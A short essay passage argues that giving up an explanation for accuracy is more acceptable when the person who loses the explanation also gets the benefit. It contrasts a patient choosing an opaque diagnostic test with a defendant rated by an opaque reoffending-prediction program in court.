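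It also matters whether the person who goes without the explanation benefits from the better performance. A patient who chooses an accurate but opaque test gives up the explanation and gets the better diagnosis herself. This may be part of why the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry readily chose accuracy in medicine. When a court uses an opaque program to predict reoffending, the public gets most of the benefit from any extra accuracy, while the defendant can't find out why the program rated him as dangerous. The public can't agree on his behalf to give up the explanation in exchange for accuracy.
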